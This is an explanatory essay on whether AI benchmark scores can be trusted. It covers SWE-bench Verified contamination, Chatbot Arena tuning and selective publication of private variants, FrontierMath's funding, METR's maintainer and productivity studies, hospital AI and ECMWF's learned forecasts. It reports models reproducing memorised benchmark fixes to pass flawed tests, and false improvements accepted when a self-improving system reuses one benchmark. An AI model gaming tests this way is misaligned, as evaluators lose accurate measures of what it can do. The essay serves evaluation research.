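The limits in Oh's test are somewhat arbitrary. For example, a lead with a win rate of 61% can pass, while one with 59% fails. Oh replies that the limits are lenient, come from earlier work in statistics, and barely affect the results. When Oh lowered the required win rate to 50%, between 35% and 75% of leads were still fragile, depending on the leaderboard.

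More seriously, these tests do not measure luck. If the tasks are independent, an average lead is d × √k standard errors from zero, where d is the effect size and k is the number of tasks. With an effect size of 0.15 on 400 tasks, the lead is three standard errors from zero, so chance is a poor explanation, but the lead still fails the effect-size test. Two equally good models can also produce a convincing win rate by chance, since a given one of them will win at least seven of ten tasks 17% of the time. Adding subjects on MMLU did not make the leads less fragile because a larger number of tasks makes the estimate of an uneven advantage more precise without making the advantage even.

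Significance tests have the opposite weakness, because with enough questions they can confirm differences too small for any user to notice. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) found that many middle-ranked models on MMLU differed significantly although their scores were very close. A claimed lead should therefore be checked for size and breadth as well as luck. Publishing the effect size, win rate and margin of error is better than publishing a pass-or-fail verdict, because readers can then apply their own limits. For example, someone who needs only the task that A won by 12 points should choose A, whatever its win rate.

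Small gains can add up, as in speech recognition, where error rates fell for decades without many dramatic steps. If ten methods each add one real point, a test with 500 questions would miss most of the single steps, but the ten-point total would be more than five standard errors. Researchers can therefore check whether small gains have added up by comparing the newest method with one from several years earlier, on questions not used to develop either.

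That comparison would not show which of the ten steps helped. A laboratory that adopts every change with a one-point lead on 500 questions will collect useless changes along with good ones, and each makes the system harder to run and understand. This risk may be acceptable for a change that costs almost nothing, but if a change doubles the cost of training, the laboratory should first pay for more runs and more questions.

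## Who should run the test, and on which data?

More runs and more questions make a score depend less on luck, but they don't help if the model was trained on the answers. Developers can also tune a model to a particular test, or run many private trials and publish only the best result. Researchers have measured examples of each problem. The remedies all require someone to keep questions from developers, so it matters who does this and who pays them.

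### Answers in the training data

SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 programming problems, comes from bug reports in open-source Python projects. A model has to change a program so that it passes tests the model cannot see. The reports, the corrected code and the release notes are on the web, where AI companies collect training data. OpenAI released the set in 2024, after software engineers had helped it remove bad problems. It stopped reporting scores on the set in February 2026, and its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives contamination and faulty tests as the two reasons.

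To look for contamination, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models about each problem for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had access to the correct fixes, so another model checked that it had not revealed too much. All three tested models had memorized some of the problems. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix for one problem from a short hint, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from another problem verbatim, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the description and fix of a third from only its ID.

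OpenAI also audited 138 problems that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them (about 82). For example, some tests required a function name that wasn't in the bug report, and others checked for fixes to bugs that weren't described there.

Flawed tests that require a name missing from the problem description favor models that have seen the original fix and can recall the name. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it recalled which software version had introduced a setting that the tests required but the description omitted.

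If nobody could solve the 82 flawed problems without such knowledge, the highest legitimate score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. Claude Opus 4.7 has since scored 87.6%. This makes small gains near the top hard to interpret, but it doesn't prove that the model remembered answers, since some of the 82 problems are very difficult rather than impossible. OpenAI did not estimate how many points memory had added to any model's score.

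### Tuning to the test

Chatbot Arena has no answer key for a model to memorise. Visitors to the site type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. LMArena, which runs the site, turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes between them.

Developers can still learn what visitors ask and which answers they like. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that 7.3% of a sample of questions from December 2024 came back word for word in January. They then trained three copies of a small language model, changing only the share of training examples that came from Chatbot Arena:

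| Arena data in training | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

ArenaHard consists of 500 questions from Chatbot Arena, and a language model judges the answers. The third copy won more than twice as often as the first, without any new method. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that ArenaHard has no human voters, so the result does not apply to Chatbot Arena. This objection fairly limits the claim, although Singh and colleagues note that the two rankings agree closely. The flat MMLU scores are weaker evidence than they look, because MMLU mostly tests knowledge, which a little extra training on conversations would hardly change.

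In April 2025, Chatbot Arena's leaderboard included a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had customised to please voters, but not yet the version that people could download. The site's organisers wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised (quoted in Willison, 2025). Under later rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a company must confirm in writing that the model it submits before release is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, the organisers remove the model until they can test it again.

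### The best of many private trials

Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4. Companies could see each variant's score and release only the one they preferred. To measure the advantage, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model under different names. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models in between.

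LMArena replied that each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points, so the gap was ordinary noise. It was, and a company with many entries can profit from that noise by keeping the luckiest one. If M variants are equally good and each score has a standard error of σ, the best score will be too high on average by

inflation = σ × e(M), where e(2) = 0.56, e(10) = 1.54, e(27) = 2.0 and e(50) = 2.25

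A margin of error of 20 points corresponds to a standard error of about 10, so the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies would look about 20 points better than it is. With four times as many votes, it would look about 10 points better than it is.

The study's simulation gave larger gains, but its reported figures are inconsistent. One passage reports about 100 points for ten variants, and another about 50 points for 20. According to *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena's technical reply, the simulation drew scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen, and that width determined the size of the gain. LMArena's estimate, based on real votes, was about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes. Even this smaller gain shrinks after release, because the new votes played no part in the selection.

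A company that tests many variants can benefit from real differences in quality as well as from noise. Two versions of a larger model from Singh's team, for example, scored 1,097 and 1,059. LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help companies find their best version, and users do benefit from that. But the leaderboard then compares one company's best of 27 with another company's only entry. LMArena says that any developer may test privately and that it published its policy in March 2024. Singh and colleagues found no academic laboratory doing so in early 2025, and they suspect that only some developers knew they could.

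Both sides had something at stake. Most of Singh's team worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, as the paper discloses. The team wanted every private score published and a limit of perhaps three variants at a time. LMArena planned a smaller change, which was to mark a company's score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes came in if the company had tested more than ten variants in parallel. Fresh votes remove the effect of luck on the chosen variant's score, but a company that tests more variants still has the advantage of more to choose from.

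### How much harm does reuse do?

There is also evidence that test sets can remain useful after heavy use. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new set of test photographs by following ImageNet's original procedure. Programs scored lower on the new photographs, but their ranking stayed largely the same. If researchers had made progress mainly by tuning their programs to the old photographs, the newest programs should have lost their lead on the new ones. The result fits Hardt's view that benchmark rankings are more reliable than benchmark scores.

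The ImageNet result is less reassuring about language models. ImageNet programs learned from a fixed set of training photographs, so researchers could tune them to the test only by seeing which changes raised their scores. Language models learn from the web, which may contain the test answers. Some models may have memorized more of these answers than others, which can change their ranking as well as their scores.

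Reuse may become a larger problem when an AI system improves itself, because it can consult the same benchmark hundreds of times. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, tested this with a program that predicts the type of forest on a piece of land. In each of 200 rounds, a language model proposed up to eight changes to the program. A rule then accepted one change or none, based on the same 2,000 examples every time. The team used 50,000 other examples to measure whether each accepted change had really helped, and ran every rule 30 times:

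| Rule for accepting changes | Accepted per run | False improvements in 30 runs | True final gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the best-scoring change | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 points |
| Evolve a population of good versions | 14.3 | 89 | 6.72 points |
| Strict test, same threshold every round | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 points |
| REUSE, the team's method | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 points |

With the second rule, 20.7% of the accepted changes were false improvements, the worst result in the experiment.

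REUSE avoids them in two ways. It returns only its decision, never a score, so the proposing model learns very little about the test examples. It also demands stronger evidence as the search goes on. As in any paired comparison, only the examples on which the old and new versions differ count, and REUSE accepts a change only if the new version wins more of these than chance could plausibly explain. The risk of error it allows for each comparison is

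δ = α / (t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p+1))

where α is the allowed risk for the whole run, t the round, p the number of changes accepted so far and K the number of proposals per round. The term C(t − 1, p) × K^p counts every sequence of decisions that could have led to this point. With α at 5% and eight proposals per round, the allowed risk is one in 640 in the first round. After two acceptances it is about one in 490 million by round ten. The early threshold is much more lenient than the fixed one in the strict test, which probably explains why REUSE accepted more useful changes.

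The careless rule in the first row still reached the same true gain as REUSE, so its 75 mistakes did little harm to the final program. The mistakes would matter more to someone who wanted to know which changes had worked, since almost one in five reported discoveries would be false. With 10,000 test examples, the strict test nearly matched REUSE. The experiment covers only one simple prediction task, and nobody knows yet whether the results hold for programs that write code or train language models.

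### Keeping questions hidden or fresh

A hidden test set prevents memorisation only if its questions stay hidden while models answer them. Companies rarely hand over their best models, so testers usually have to send the questions to the company's servers. ARC Prize therefore keeps two hidden sets. It uses the 120 fully private tasks for its competition and the "semi-private" set for commercial models, whose makers must not retain the data. *ARC Prize 2025* says the semi-private tasks still carry some risk of leaking.

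ARC Prize also compares each system's scores on public and semi-private tasks, and accepts an outsider's new score only if the two scores are close enough. The limit is ten percentage points on ARC-AGI-1, which would just cover the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's nine-point drop. On ARC-AGI-2, where the two sets of tasks are more equal in difficulty, the limit is three points. The foundation releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year, before too many of the old tasks have leaked.

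Developers can instead submit their code, so that the questions can stay with the tester. ARC Prize requires outside entries that it agrees to verify to run with one click and finish in under 12 hours. Its staff read the code to check that it does not record the questions, then swap in the hidden questions and run it. The entrant's own solution must be open source, but it may call commercial models over the internet. Those calls send the hidden questions outside the tester's computers, so ARC Prize rarely verifies entries that rely on a service it does not trust.

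Fresh questions protect a test even when the model runs on its maker's servers. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, June 2026) reported that the best model scored 6 out of 10 on First Proof, a set of previously unseen mathematical problems. However, new questions are expensive, and each is fresh only the first time it is used. Scores from different sets are also hard to compare, because one set may be easier than another.

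Some testers use questions that nobody has answered. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes 68 problems that were open in August 2026, each with a formal statement in Lean that a model has to prove or disprove within a fixed budget. There is no answer key to leak, although an old solution could turn up in an obscure paper, as happened with the ten problems that OpenAI credited GPT-5 with solving. This approach works only where a computer can check the answer, and a low score may mean only that the problems are too hard for anyone.

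### Outside examiners

ARC Prize has published rules for looking after hidden test questions and running the tests. Staff and board members with a personal interest in a company take no part in decisions about its results. The foundation publishes a result within 30 days of a model's release, or within 30 days of the test if the model is already public, and no sponsor can delay publication. Three outside academics review the rules, but not each result.

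These rules leave out many newcomers. A commercial model normally qualifies for the verified leaderboard only if its maker earns more than $10 million a month from its online service. ARC Prize argues that companies with many customers are under pressure to build models that work beyond the benchmark. It also has limited money and wants few outsiders to see its hidden tasks. But a small company with an unfamiliar method, such as Subquadratic in May 2026, needs an outside test more than OpenAI does.

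Government institutes can test models without depending on AI companies for money. But NIST's programme covers only models that developers volunteer, so a developer that expects a bad result can choose not to take part.

Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, propose sharing the work among many people. In their scheme, PeerBench, anyone with verified credentials can write a secret test and the program that scores it. The author first submits a hash, a short code computed from the test that would change if anybody altered it later. Registered models then take the test, and at least three reviewers judge its quality. After a time, the organisers retire the test and publish it with all the answers, so that outsiders can check it against the hash. The leaderboard gives each test a weight:

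w = max(0, 0.7 × quality + 0.3 × min(2, ρ/100))

Here quality runs from −1 to 2, and ρ is the author's reputation from earlier tests. A test of quality 1.5 by an author with a reputation of 100 gets a weight of 1.35.

PeerBench spreads trust among several parties, but it cannot treat every model equally. A model tested late may face questions that its developer already saw when an earlier model answered them. Testing all models together is fairer, but developers then have to wait for the next round. Wohnig and colleagues want to offer both immediate and simultaneous testing. Reviewers also gain standing by agreeing with the consensus, which could discourage a lone reviewer from reporting a flaw. PeerBench was only a prototype in 2025, and the paper gives no evidence that its scores are more reliable than those of other benchmarks.

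### What independence consists of

An organisation that tests a model can be independent of the model's developer in some respects but not others, as the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath shows. Epoch AI, a research organisation, announced the benchmark in November 2024 and described its problems as unpublished. On 20 December OpenAI reported that its new model o3 had solved just over 25% of them. Epoch AI disclosed the same day that OpenAI had supported the benchmark. In January a contractor complained in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's support.

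Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned. It had access to the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to 50 that Epoch AI was still preparing as a holdout set. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it could not share the problems with others unless OpenAI agreed.

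Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and said the organisation should have negotiated harder for openness. He added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Fortune (2025) asked OpenAI whether it had used its access but had received no answer by publication. Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote publicly that the company had not used any FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3.

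Outsiders could not check either assurance. A company that promised not to train on the problems could also still test many versions of a model on them and keep the best. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed the o3 score was genuine but said Epoch could not vouch for it before testing the model on the holdout set.

Four questions separate the parts of independence:

| | FrontierMath, first 300 problems | ARC-AGI, verified scores | PeerBench, as proposed |
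|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | OpenAI | Donors, including AI companies | Submission fees and public funds |
| Who picks the tasks? | Epoch AI and mathematicians | ARC Prize | Many authors, weighted by reviewers |
| Who holds the answers? | Epoch AI, and OpenAI for most problems | ARC Prize | Authors and organisers, until publication |
| Who may publish a bad result? | Epoch AI | ARC Prize, within 30 days | The organisers, for every registered model |

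A test can still be credible if a company being tested pays for it. ARC Prize announced that five AI companies sponsored ARC-AGI-3, but they get no access to the hidden tasks. The most serious problem with FrontierMath was that the company paying for it also had most of the answers, while its competitors had none. Epoch AI did keep the right to publish bad results. Subquadratic commissioned Appen to test its models, and it is unclear from Appen's published briefs whether Appen had that right.

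The choice of tasks can favour a system even when everybody is honest. Wohnig and colleagues give the example of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Its organisers kept only questions that five particular models had failed, so those models were bound to score badly, while an equally capable sixth model could get some right.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 hardest FrontierMath problems, while Epoch AI held back the other 20 so that it could check whether access gave OpenAI's models an advantage. In two runs in 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems at least once: five of the 20 held-back problems (25%) and three of the 28 others (11%). Cheating would have produced a higher rate on the problems OpenAI had access to. Eight solved problems are too few to rule out a small advantage.

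Keeping problems secret also limits how many people can check them for mistakes. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a new version released in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the FrontierMath problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Publishing the problems might not have exposed the errors sooner, since SWE-bench Verified was public for a year and a half before OpenAI reported its 82 flawed problems. Testers also have to pay experts to review the questions that strong models keep getting wrong.

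## Does a high score mean that the system works in use?

Hidden questions and outside examiners can make a score trustworthy, but it still measures performance on one set of tasks, and the people who rely on a system have other tasks. Good scores have predicted how well systems work in use fairly well in weather forecasting and poorly in some hospitals.

### What follows from a score

Freiesleben and Zezulka treat a benchmark as a measuring instrument, much like an intelligence test, and separate the conclusions people draw from it. Each further conclusion needs its own conditions as well as the earlier ones. Four of their steps look like this for the receipt reader:

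| Conclusion | Example | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | It will do equally well on new receipts of the same kind | The test data are independent of the system, randomly drawn and numerous enough |
| Extrapolation | It will do equally well on other collections of receipts | Performance is stable across related data and problems, and the score is informative about other ways of scoring |
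| Conceptualisation | It is good at reading receipts | The problem captures the task, the data cover its range, and the score reflects success |
| Decision | The accounts department should use it | The rule for using it reflects costs and benefits, treats groups fairly and has no harmful wider effects |

Extrapolation depends on external validity, and conceptualisation depends on construct validity. Claiming only that one system beat another on these 200 receipts requires little more than marking their answers correctly.

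ImageNet shows how a scoring rule can weaken construct validity. The contest allowed five guesses per photograph and counted an answer as correct if any guess matched the official label. Suppose a photograph shows a dog in a street with a mailbox, and the label is "miniature schnauzer". A program that guesses miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan gets full marks, while one that guesses standard schnauzer, giant schnauzer, mailbox, street sign and Irish terrier gets none. Few people would say that the first program understood the picture better. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite an estimate that about a fifth of ImageNet's pictures have more than one plausible label.

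Drawing a conclusion from a low score also requires assumptions. In 2017, researchers entered 160 models in a contest to predict how the lives of 15-year-olds had turned out, using surveys of more than 4,200 families. On a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for whether a parent had been laid off. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that these scores show such outcomes can't be predicted only if the models were varied enough, the dataset was large enough and the surveys had asked about the relevant factors.

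### Why rankings can travel when scores do not

Vision programs had already kept their ranking on new ImageNet photographs that Recht and colleagues collected in the original way. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) tried a far larger change in *ImageNot*, building a dataset with as many categories as ImageNet and about as many pictures, but as different as possible in other respects. They chose 1,000 categories unrelated to ImageNet's. Software picked pictures from the web whose captions resembled a category's dictionary definition, and nobody checked the labels, so many were wrong. The two datasets differ so much that a program could identify which one a picture came from 97% of the time.

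Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine network designs, ranging from AlexNet to designs of the early 2020s, from scratch on the new pictures. They knew the designs' ranking on ImageNet and could have kept tuning until they reproduced it. To prevent this, they decided beforehand which settings they could change and gave every design the same budget for tuning and training.

Scores fell sharply on the other dataset, from 57% on ImageNet to about 40% for AlexNet and from 85% to about 60% for the best design. The ranking of all nine designs stayed the same. The relative improvement did too, with the best design about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets.

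A simple model shows how this can happen. If a random share e of the labels is wrong, a program that is really right with probability a will score roughly

observed score = (1 − e) × a

The factor (1 − e) is the same for every program, so wrong labels lower all scores without changing their order or ratios. With e at 30%, scores of 85% and 57% become 60% and 40%, close to what Salaudeen and Hardt measured. Their pictures were also more varied within each category, so wrong labels are probably not the whole explanation. But the same reasoning applies to anything that makes a test harder for every program to a similar degree.

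A ranking changes when new conditions hurt one system more than another. If one receipt reader finds the total by its bold type and another adds up the items, they may do equally well until they are tested on receipts without bold type. Salaudeen and Hardt mention earlier work in which ImageNet's ranking carried over less cleanly to some smaller, older datasets. Some of the nine designs they tested had very similar accuracies on ImageNet. When they trained the designs on another small dataset, the error bars of most of the best ones overlapped.

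The experiment also compared designs rather than finished programs, because each network learned from the new pictures before the test. A hospital that buys a finished program usually doesn't retrain it on its own patients, so it can't count on the same result. A ranking is enough to choose between two designs, but deciding whether to use either one also requires knowing how often it is wrong. The top-ranked design on ImageNot still got about 40% of the pictures wrong.

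### Easy questions, every time

A user who cannot check every answer needs to know how often a system fails on ordinary work. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a November 2026 paper by Google researchers, addresses this with 544 questions that most people can answer, written in families of four close variants. The system must, for example, say how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, or name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

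Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, and the best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Each of the five also succeeded at least once in every family of questions. But when success was required every time, across repeated runs and variants, they averaged 85.8%. The weakest model's score for succeeding at least once was 80 points higher than its score for succeeding every time.

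For the best models, most of the drop is what we would expect if errors on each try were independent. A model with a 96% chance of getting each answer right would get four in a row right 85% of the time, and one with a 98% chance would do so 92% of the time. The five models scored between 80.5% and 92.4% on the stricter measure. A careful reader could therefore have worked out most of what the stricter score shows about them from the single-try score, but the stricter score makes the practical meaning much clearer. An agent that has to complete 20 such steps without a mistake, with a 98% chance of getting each one right, will succeed only about two times in three.

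Questions about pictures accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with them than with text questions. A clerk's assistant that reads only typed text may therefore be more dependable than you would expect from the overall figures, and one that reads photographs may be less dependable.

Models should fail less often on ordinary easy questions than on this exam, because of how Kelly and colleagues chose its questions. They kept an opening question for a family only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and only if a failure would look absurd. The five models came from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The selection did not obviously favour Google's models, since Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that a competitor's model came first.

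### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Kelly and colleagues used questions with one right answer. In most paid work, other people have to accept the result, and they care about things that automatic tests do not check. SWE-bench Verified counts a model's code as correct if it passes a project's tests. In a real project, the code also has to satisfy a maintainer, one of the programmers who decide what goes into the software.

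METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects review 296 AI-written changes (METR, 2026). The changes came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The maintainers said whether they would accept each change or ask for revisions, and why. Nobody told them whether a person or a model had written each change.

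Maintainers can disagree about good code as well. METR therefore mixed in 47 of the original human solutions, all of which the projects had once accepted. This time the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR used this figure as its yardstick:

adjusted acceptance = share of the model's changes accepted / 0.68

If maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted rate is 50%. On this scale, the models scored an average of 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automatic tests. METR concludes that maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests.

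The baseline used for the adjustment comes from only 47 changes and has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so a raw rate of 34% could correspond to an adjusted rate anywhere between 42% and 62%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. Even when METR counted every change that maintainers considered more than 80% of the way to acceptable, the models' scores were still about half their test scores, so the result did not depend only on final details of style.

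Some of the rejected code had passed the tests but broke something else or did not fix the reported problem. Other code worked but was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the number of accepted changes hardly rose, but many attempts that would once have failed the tests now had only faults of style. The step to Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved the style, so an automatic score would have missed much of that improvement.

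METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review, and better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints. However, METR told maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favored the models. The changes were short (the average human solution was about 17 lines), and models released since then may do better. The study still shows why a score of 60% on such a benchmark does not mean that a model can take over 60% of a project's repairs.

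### Do programmers finish sooner with AI?

Code that needs revision may still save time, and code that a maintainer would accept may take more time to obtain than it saves. The direct way to find out whether AI saves time is to time people at work. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) did this in a trial at METR between February and June 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*.

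Sixteen programmers supplied 246 tasks from large, long-running projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Otherwise, the programmers might have used AI mainly on tasks that suited it, and the comparison would have mixed the tool's effect with differences between tasks. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

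The programmers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had shortened them by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer, so the slowdown could have been slight, but a 20% reduction in time is very hard to reconcile with the data.

The models of that time could solve roughly 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified on their own, so the slowdown surprised both METR and the programmers. The two results are compatible because the benchmark did not measure the time people spend on instructions, waiting and corrections, and because these programmers knew their projects so well that they were already fast. All sixteen were experts working in familiar code, so the study cannot show whether beginners or people starting a new program would also slow down.

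METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) published the results in February:

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten returning programmers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new programmers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

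These numbers suggest a gain, but METR itself calls them unreliable. More programmers than before refused to join the study because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One programmer avoided submitting tasks that took two hours with AI and twenty hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

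Missing tasks can hide a large effect. Suppose AI halves the time needed for half of all tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If programmers submit only the tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the trial will show no gain. METR therefore considers its new estimates a likely lower bound on the benefit. It believes that AI was saving programmers more time in early 2026 than a year before, but it can't determine from the trial how much more. Some people also worked on a second task while an AI agent worked on the first, so the recorded hours were doubtful too.

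Surveys avoid these problems but depend on people's impressions. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, participants estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2, depending on the question, and their speed by a median of 3. For March 2025, they estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3. That was during the first trial, when the timed programmers were slower with AI but believed they were faster. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the survey had different participants and was mostly about value. But METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between impression and measurement, reported the smallest gains of any group.

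Together, the studies suggest that AI tools became more useful to programmers between early 2025 and early 2026, as benchmark scores had indicated. They do not reliably show how many hours a given gain in benchmark score saves. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, and trials that assign each person to work either always with AI or always without it.

### Warnings and scans in hospitals

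Hospitals have a longer tradition of testing whether a result holds elsewhere, and a well-known failure shows why. Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to many American hospitals, offered a program that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the program. The AUC is the probability that the program gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

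Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the program at the University of Michigan's hospital and published the results in JAMA Internal Medicine in 2021. They measured an AUC of 0.63 over 38,455 hospital stays. At the alert level they examined, the program raised an alarm in 6,971 stays, or 18%. Only 843 of these patients, about one in eight, had sepsis. The program missed another 1,709 patients with sepsis, 67% of all those who had it. A hospital could not have learned from the AUC alone how many false alarms its nurses would have to handle.

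Poor construct validity partly explains the gap. Epic had developed the program with a different definition of sepsis from the one Wong and colleagues applied. Its inputs also included what doctors had already ordered, such as antibiotics. A program can score well by using signs that a doctor already suspects sepsis, but its warning then comes too late to help the doctor. When researchers at Michigan later counted only the predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the program did about as well as chance.

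An accurate program can still fail to help patients if staff ignore it or trust it too much. Randomised trials can measure the effect on patients directly. The Swedish MASAI trial, whose final results appeared in The Lancet in January 2026, divided about 106,000 women who came for breast cancer screening into two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan. In the other, an AI program rated each scan's risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read each scan with the highest rating, and one radiologist read each of the others.

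Screening with AI found 338 cancers, compared with 262 in the control group, and radiologists had 44% fewer readings. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, so detecting more is not always a benefit. The trial therefore also counted the cancers that doctors diagnosed between one screening and the next, which often include aggressive tumours that the screening had missed. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the control group. Chance could easily explain the difference, but the trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was no worse, and it did.

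This is much stronger evidence than an AUC on stored scans, because the test included the women, the radiologists and their working routine. But the trial used one AI program with one manufacturer's scanners in one country, so a hospital with different scanners or less experienced radiologists would have to check whether the result holds there.

### From WeatherBench to the daily forecast

Weather forecasting has the fullest record of a learned method moving from a benchmark into daily use. Physics-based models have produced forecasts since the 1950s by solving equations for the motion and heat of the air. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs one called the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), which many forecasters consider the best in the world.

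In 2020, Stephan Rasp and colleagues published WeatherBench, a benchmark that gave machine learning researchers a shared record of past weather and common scores. Within three years, models from Huawei, Google DeepMind and NVIDIA were making forecasts roughly as accurate as those of the IFS with a tiny fraction of the computation. Researchers tested these models against the best existing system, whereas they had compared many other neural networks with slow equation solvers. *MAUSAM* (2025), a study of the South Asian monsoon, describes the usual baselines in a WeatherBench-style test: ECMWF's single forecast on a detailed 9-kilometre grid, a set of 50 forecasts with slightly different starting conditions, and the average of that set.

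The average of the 50 forecasts matters because most tests square the errors, which favours vague forecasts. Suppose a storm will drop 40 millimetres of rain on one of two towns, and either is equally likely. A forecaster who names one town is exactly right half the time and 40 millimetres out in both towns otherwise, an average squared error of 800. A forecaster who predicts 20 millimetres for both towns is always wrong but has an average squared error of only 400. Models trained to minimise squared error therefore tend to produce blurred forecasts, as does averaging many forecasts. If researchers compared a blurred model only with a single sharp forecast, part of the model's lead could come from the blurring.

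ECMWF built its own learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works. The model takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, predicts the state six hours ahead, and then uses that prediction as input for the next step. Forty steps make a ten-day forecast, which takes two and a half minutes on one chip.

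From October 2023, ECMWF ran the model four times a day and published the forecasts. After 16 months, on 25 February 2025, it declared the model operational, with round-the-clock support. Such a trial is an unusually secure hidden test because nobody can train a model on weather that hasn't happened yet. It also tests the model under the conditions of real use, including the quality of the incoming data and the deadline.

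Moldovan and colleagues tested an updated version of AIFS on all of 2023, which was not in its training data. For standard measures of pressure and temperature in the Northern Hemisphere, AIFS was 12 to 24 hours ahead of the physics model in the medium range, from a few days to about two weeks out. With a 24-hour lead, its six-day forecast is as good as the physics model's five-day forecast. Moldovan and colleagues acknowledge that they could have raised the headline scores further by training the model to blur its forecasts more, but they decided against it to keep the weather maps realistic.

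The update also addressed faults in the trial version, which had sometimes predicted negative rainfall and far too much drizzle despite its strong headline scores. Moldovan and colleagues added a final layer that turns negative amounts into zero during training. When they retrained the model without this limit, its rain forecasts were only about as good as the old version's, which supports their explanation that the limit produced the gain. The first operational version still had another problem with rain, which ECMWF corrected in August 2025.

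On 1 July 2025, ECMWF added a learned ensemble, a set of 51 forecasts that shows the range of possible weather (ECMWF, 2025). Blurring helps an ensemble much less, because a good ensemble has to reproduce the real spread of outcomes. According to ECMWF's newsletter, both the single forecast and the ensemble were better than their physics-based counterparts on most measures, and their errors were typically 5% to 15% lower in the medium range. Errors in the position of tropical cyclones also fell substantially. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026) gives the same range for the whole year's assessment.

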